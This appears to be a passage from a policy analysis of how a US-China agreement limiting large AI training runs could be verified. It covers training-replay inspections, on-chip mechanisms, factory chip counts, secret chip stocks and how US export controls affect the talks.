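Inspectors could then check what a data centre is training by repeating small parts of the work. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data used between one copy and the next. An inspector would choose one interval without warning, repeat that part of the training on a trusted computer and compare the result with the saved copy. Repeating 1 percent of the training would take about 1 percent of the original computing power. Researchers still have to make this work reliably at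 the scale of frontier models, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips.

The bigger obstacle is secrecy, because the inspector would be handling the model and its training data. Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?* reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal opposed even talks with China in May, partly because he expected them to lead to intellectual property theft. Trump said in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," CBS News reports. A sealed computer could in principle report only whether the results match, but both countries would first have to trust it.

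Neither country yet has the domestic inspectors that verification would require. Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind a public service, but the rules don't give outside evaluators continuing access during development, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* in The Indian Express. Amodei's plan to place such evaluators in American laboratories is still a proposal, though some companies have promised to admit them voluntarily.

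**On-chip mechanisms.** The simplest on-chip mechanisms are location checks, which Nvidia has begun to use. A more advanced chip could keep a tamper-proof record of its work, or stop working unless it regularly received a new permission code. Engineers would have to protect such chips from a government that owns them and can take them apart in its own laboratories. Most chips already in use lack these features, and software updates can add only some of them.

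Beijing would also have to accept the design. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 chip. MacCarthy says the Chinese authorities see American chips as a vulnerability that Washington could exploit at will. A chip that an American company can switch off remotely would confirm that fear. Both sides would need to examine the design, and inspectors would need similar access to Huawei's chips.

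**Monitoring factories.** So few factories make advanced chips that inspectors could watch all the known ones. TSMC and the three big memory companies already know how much they produce. Getting inspectors into the Chinese factories that supply Huawei would be harder, because American sanctions give those factories good reason to hide their output.

Inspectors would have to count finished chips as well as wafers. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 chips on each, and 40 percent of the chips work. It has 240,000 working chips. If it reports that only 30 percent work, it can declare 180,000 and divert the other 60,000.

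| Method | What works today | What needs development | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | serial numbers, sales records, random checks | a shared list that includes Chinese chips | undeclared older stocks |
| Data-centre inspection | finding large sites, measuring their power use | checking training without exposing secrets | small or disguised sites |
| On-chip mechanisms | basic location checks | tamper-proof records and permission codes | older chips, physical tampering |
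| Factory monitoring | manufacturers' own production records | foreign inspectors in Chinese factories | false yields, secret factories |

### Secret stocks and better algorithms

A secret stock of chips is less dangerous if it is small enough to make cheating slow. Suppose a forbidden model would take 90 days to train on 100,000 chips. With a secret stock of 10,000, it would take 900 days. In that time a defector might reveal the project, or inspectors might notice purchases of servers and memory.

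Better methods shorten that time. After a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, like the one Moonshot reported for Kimi K3, the secret stock would need only 360 days. To keep the same model out of reach, negotiators would also have to cut the legal limit on computing power to 40 percent of its original level, and cut it again after each such improvement. Inspectors would not know what methods a laboratory had discovered in secret.

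A company could also get around a limit on training by distilling or stealing a powerful model, since it would not have to repeat the original training. The limit would therefore need good security to go with it. A training limit also would not cover improvements that come from letting a finished model work for longer on each problem.

These weaknesses matter most for an agreement meant to last many years. Inspectors could probably detect a very large training project that did not hide its power supply in time to respond, especially if both countries declared their biggest data centres. A limit on the largest projects that lasts a few months is therefore much easier to verify than a permanent ban on AI that reaches a certain level of ability.

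### Do chip controls help or hurt an agreement?

BIS released its rule on rented chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the rule took effect the day they met, Lin reports. Bessent, whose department helped write the rule, also represents the United States in the AI dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

The rule did not stop the summit. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. But the following week Beijing extended its suspension of export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony, several days before the deadline, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. A Chinese airline also ordered 50 Boeing jets. MacCarthy had predicted that the AI talks would survive tighter controls, although he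 thinks the controls mainly push China towards self-sufficiency.

This is evidence that Beijing will keep talking under pressure, at least for a few weeks. But Beijing made no known concession on AI in return, so it doesn't show that the controls gave Washington leverage over AI safety. The two sides had deliberately kept chips out of their September talks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University recommended such a separation in May because it might improve the atmosphere (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). It probably does, but Washington can't offer to lift chip controls in exchange for inspections if the talks exclude chips. The United States did trade away restrictions in 2025, but in exchange for rare earths.

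The controls could still help indirectly. Chan thinks Trump is more willing to discuss AI because he is confident that the United States is ahead.

The damage to trust may appear later. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told Hindustan Times that Beijing was "having some patience" and had many ways to retaliate. On 1 December the ministry accused Washington of using the new rules to suppress Chinese AI (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*). If Chinese officials believe this, they will suspect that inspectors sent to count chips are also looking for more technology to restrict.

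Withholding chipmaking machines from China makes verification easier because it leaves fewer factories to monitor. Withholding finished chips may make verification harder by moving Chinese companies to Huawei's chips from American ones, whose makers keep records and can add location checks. A register that relied on American companies would miss Huawei's chips, so it would cover less of China's computing power as Huawei's share grew.

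The rule on rented chips could both help and hinder verification. It requires data centres abroad to identify large Chinese customers, and the records could help verify an agreement. But those data centres are the easiest places to check what Chinese companies are training, because they are in third countries and depend on American chips. If the rule pushes that work back to China, Chinese companies will do less of it, but outsiders will be less able to see what they are training.

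Lifting the controls would not necessarily restore a shared supply chain. China can already buy H200s under licence, and Bessent said in November that the country had ordered very few because it wants to develop its own chips. An agreement that covers training would therefore have to include Huawei's chips from the start, whatever Washington decides about Nvidia's.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.
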